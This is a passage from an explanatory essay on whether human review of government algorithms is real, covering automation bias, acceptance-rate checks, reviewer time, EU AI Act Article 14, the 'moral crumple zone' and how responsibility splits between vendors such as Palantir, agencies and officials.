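Monitoring overrides is cheaper, but the agency has to count the errors reviewers correct separately from the right answers they spoil, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does. According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate. One sign of excessive reliance is that reviewers accept more proposals than the function gets right. If a function is right 90 per cent of the time and reviewers accept 97 per cent of its proposals, they must be accepting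 at least 7 wrong ones in every 100. To use this test, the agency must measure the function's accuracy by carefully rechecking a random sample of proposals, including accepted ones. Green also wants agencies to check overrides for racial disparities.

### Time, and freedom to refuse

Direct tests of a fixed time per case are hard to find, and the related evidence is mixed. The 30-second wait helped in the meal experiment, but earlier research cited by Becker and colleagues found that a forced delay did not stop people from missing rare targets in visual search. A delay can help only if the reviewer has something useful to do in that time, and rereading the same summary for ten minutes won't reveal a false merge. Limiting each reviewer's caseload and providing access to the original records therefore seems better than putting a timer on the "accept" button.

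There is even less direct evidence for letting officials refuse the software's output without penalty. Green observes that officials in most high-stakes settings are already allowed to override the software, but formal permission can mean little in practice. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may feel they have to accept output that they or their managers regard as objective. An agency that requires written reasons only for refusals could instead ask for them in a random sample of both refusals and acceptances.

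Few of these experiments involved people who do this kind of work for a government. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, a British study of analysts' decisions, was still recruiting in August 2026. It plans to recruit about 24 participants for each version of the experiment, which is enough to detect only fairly large effects.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

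Article 14 of the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a set of abilities. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
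5. Intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, the EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) calls the practical meaning of this requirement contentious.

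A benefits reviewer with 108 seconds has the fourth ability, since she can click "reject". She may lack the first and third, because a summary won't show her that the function has started to confuse two people. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection if training doesn't remove the bias. The list also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or mention cases that the software never sends to a reviewer. An agency could still use the list to test reviewers, by giving them a function with a known fault and checking whether they notice the fault and stop the function.

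### The moral crumple zone

Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because face recognition software misidentified him. According to Green, representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline.

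The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The Detroit detective fits the description only partly. An investigator can and should look for independent evidence before making an arrest on a lead that is wrong 24 times in 25. Green still holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they introduced software known to have low accuracy on Black faces in a largely Black city. Daniel, the caseworker, fits the description better. The audit log attaches his name to a suspension he never reviewed. He could have chosen a different setting in March, but he had no chance to stop that suspension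 in June.

Human review can also let an agency promote an algorithm's strengths and then play down its role when challenged. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that required human review.

### Who controls what

Assigning responsibility fairly requires knowing what each party could have changed.

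| | What it controls | Example from the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Functions, default settings, what the review screen can show, warnings, contract terms, choice of customers | Open proposals disappear from view after 24 hours |
| Agency | The purchase, data, thresholds, permissions, staffing, rules for refusals and appeals | Two reviewers for 400 proposals a day |
| Official | Which records to open, whether to ask questions, whether to accept, whether to report a fault | Accepts the proposal about Mary Okafor without opening the payroll record |

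Setting an alert threshold is a policy choice for the agency, even though it can look like a technical detail. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) explains that a lower threshold for police alerts lets officers intervene earlier but also exposes more people to police attention. The officers who respond to alerts did not set the threshold, which affects how many innocent people are flagged.

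Mary Okafor's reviewer deserves much of the blame if she had half an hour and never opened the payroll record, but much less if she had only 108 seconds.

### Can the vendor say that the customer decides?

In a 2020 blog post quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* (2025), Palantir called itself "a data processor, not a data controller" and said its customers define what can and can't be done with their data. This is largely right about the agency's row of the table, since Palantir doesn't hire the reviewers or decide whose benefit to stop. But being a data processor doesn't determine who is responsible for a badly designed review screen.

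Palantir's human rights policy also weakens any claim that it bears no responsibility. The company writes there that the best defences against harmful uses are to build privacy and security into its products and to vet risks before it takes on work. If design and vetting can prevent harm, Palantir controls important safeguards and has to answer for how it uses them. It has also told EFF that its legal responsibilities are only "the floor" for its risk assessments, so it can't defend itself simply by saying that it obeyed the law.

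The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants Palantir to assess human rights risks before and during its government contracts, specify permitted and forbidden uses in those contracts, and monitor how customers use the software. Monitoring is the hardest of these because a vendor that watched every search would need access to some of the government's most sensitive files, and many critics of Palantir would object to that. But a contract could require the agency to report summary figures, such as the number of proposals, the acceptance rate and the errors found in random checks. The vendor could then notice when human review was failing without seeing anyone's file.

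Palantir's March 2026 letter cited audit logs as a safeguard. EFF replied that logs protect people only if someone uses them to detect harm and then changes the design, the access or the contract. The agency would have to do some of this, but Palantir could do the rest because it writes the software and signs the contracts.

### Facts an outsider would need

To judge whether review in a particular agency is real, an outsider would need to know:

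- which actions take effect without anyone's approval, and who can change that setting
- what happens to the person affected while a case waits for review
- what the reviewer sees, and whether she can open the original records and contact the person
- how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, and how long a proper check takes
- how many known errors reviewers caught in a test, and how many correct proposals they refused
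- how many cases the agency checks at random among those that the software did not select
- what a refusal costs the reviewer in extra work, missed targets or trouble with a manager
- whom the affected person can contact, and how often that official reverses a decision
- what the agency or the vendor changed after the last serious mistake
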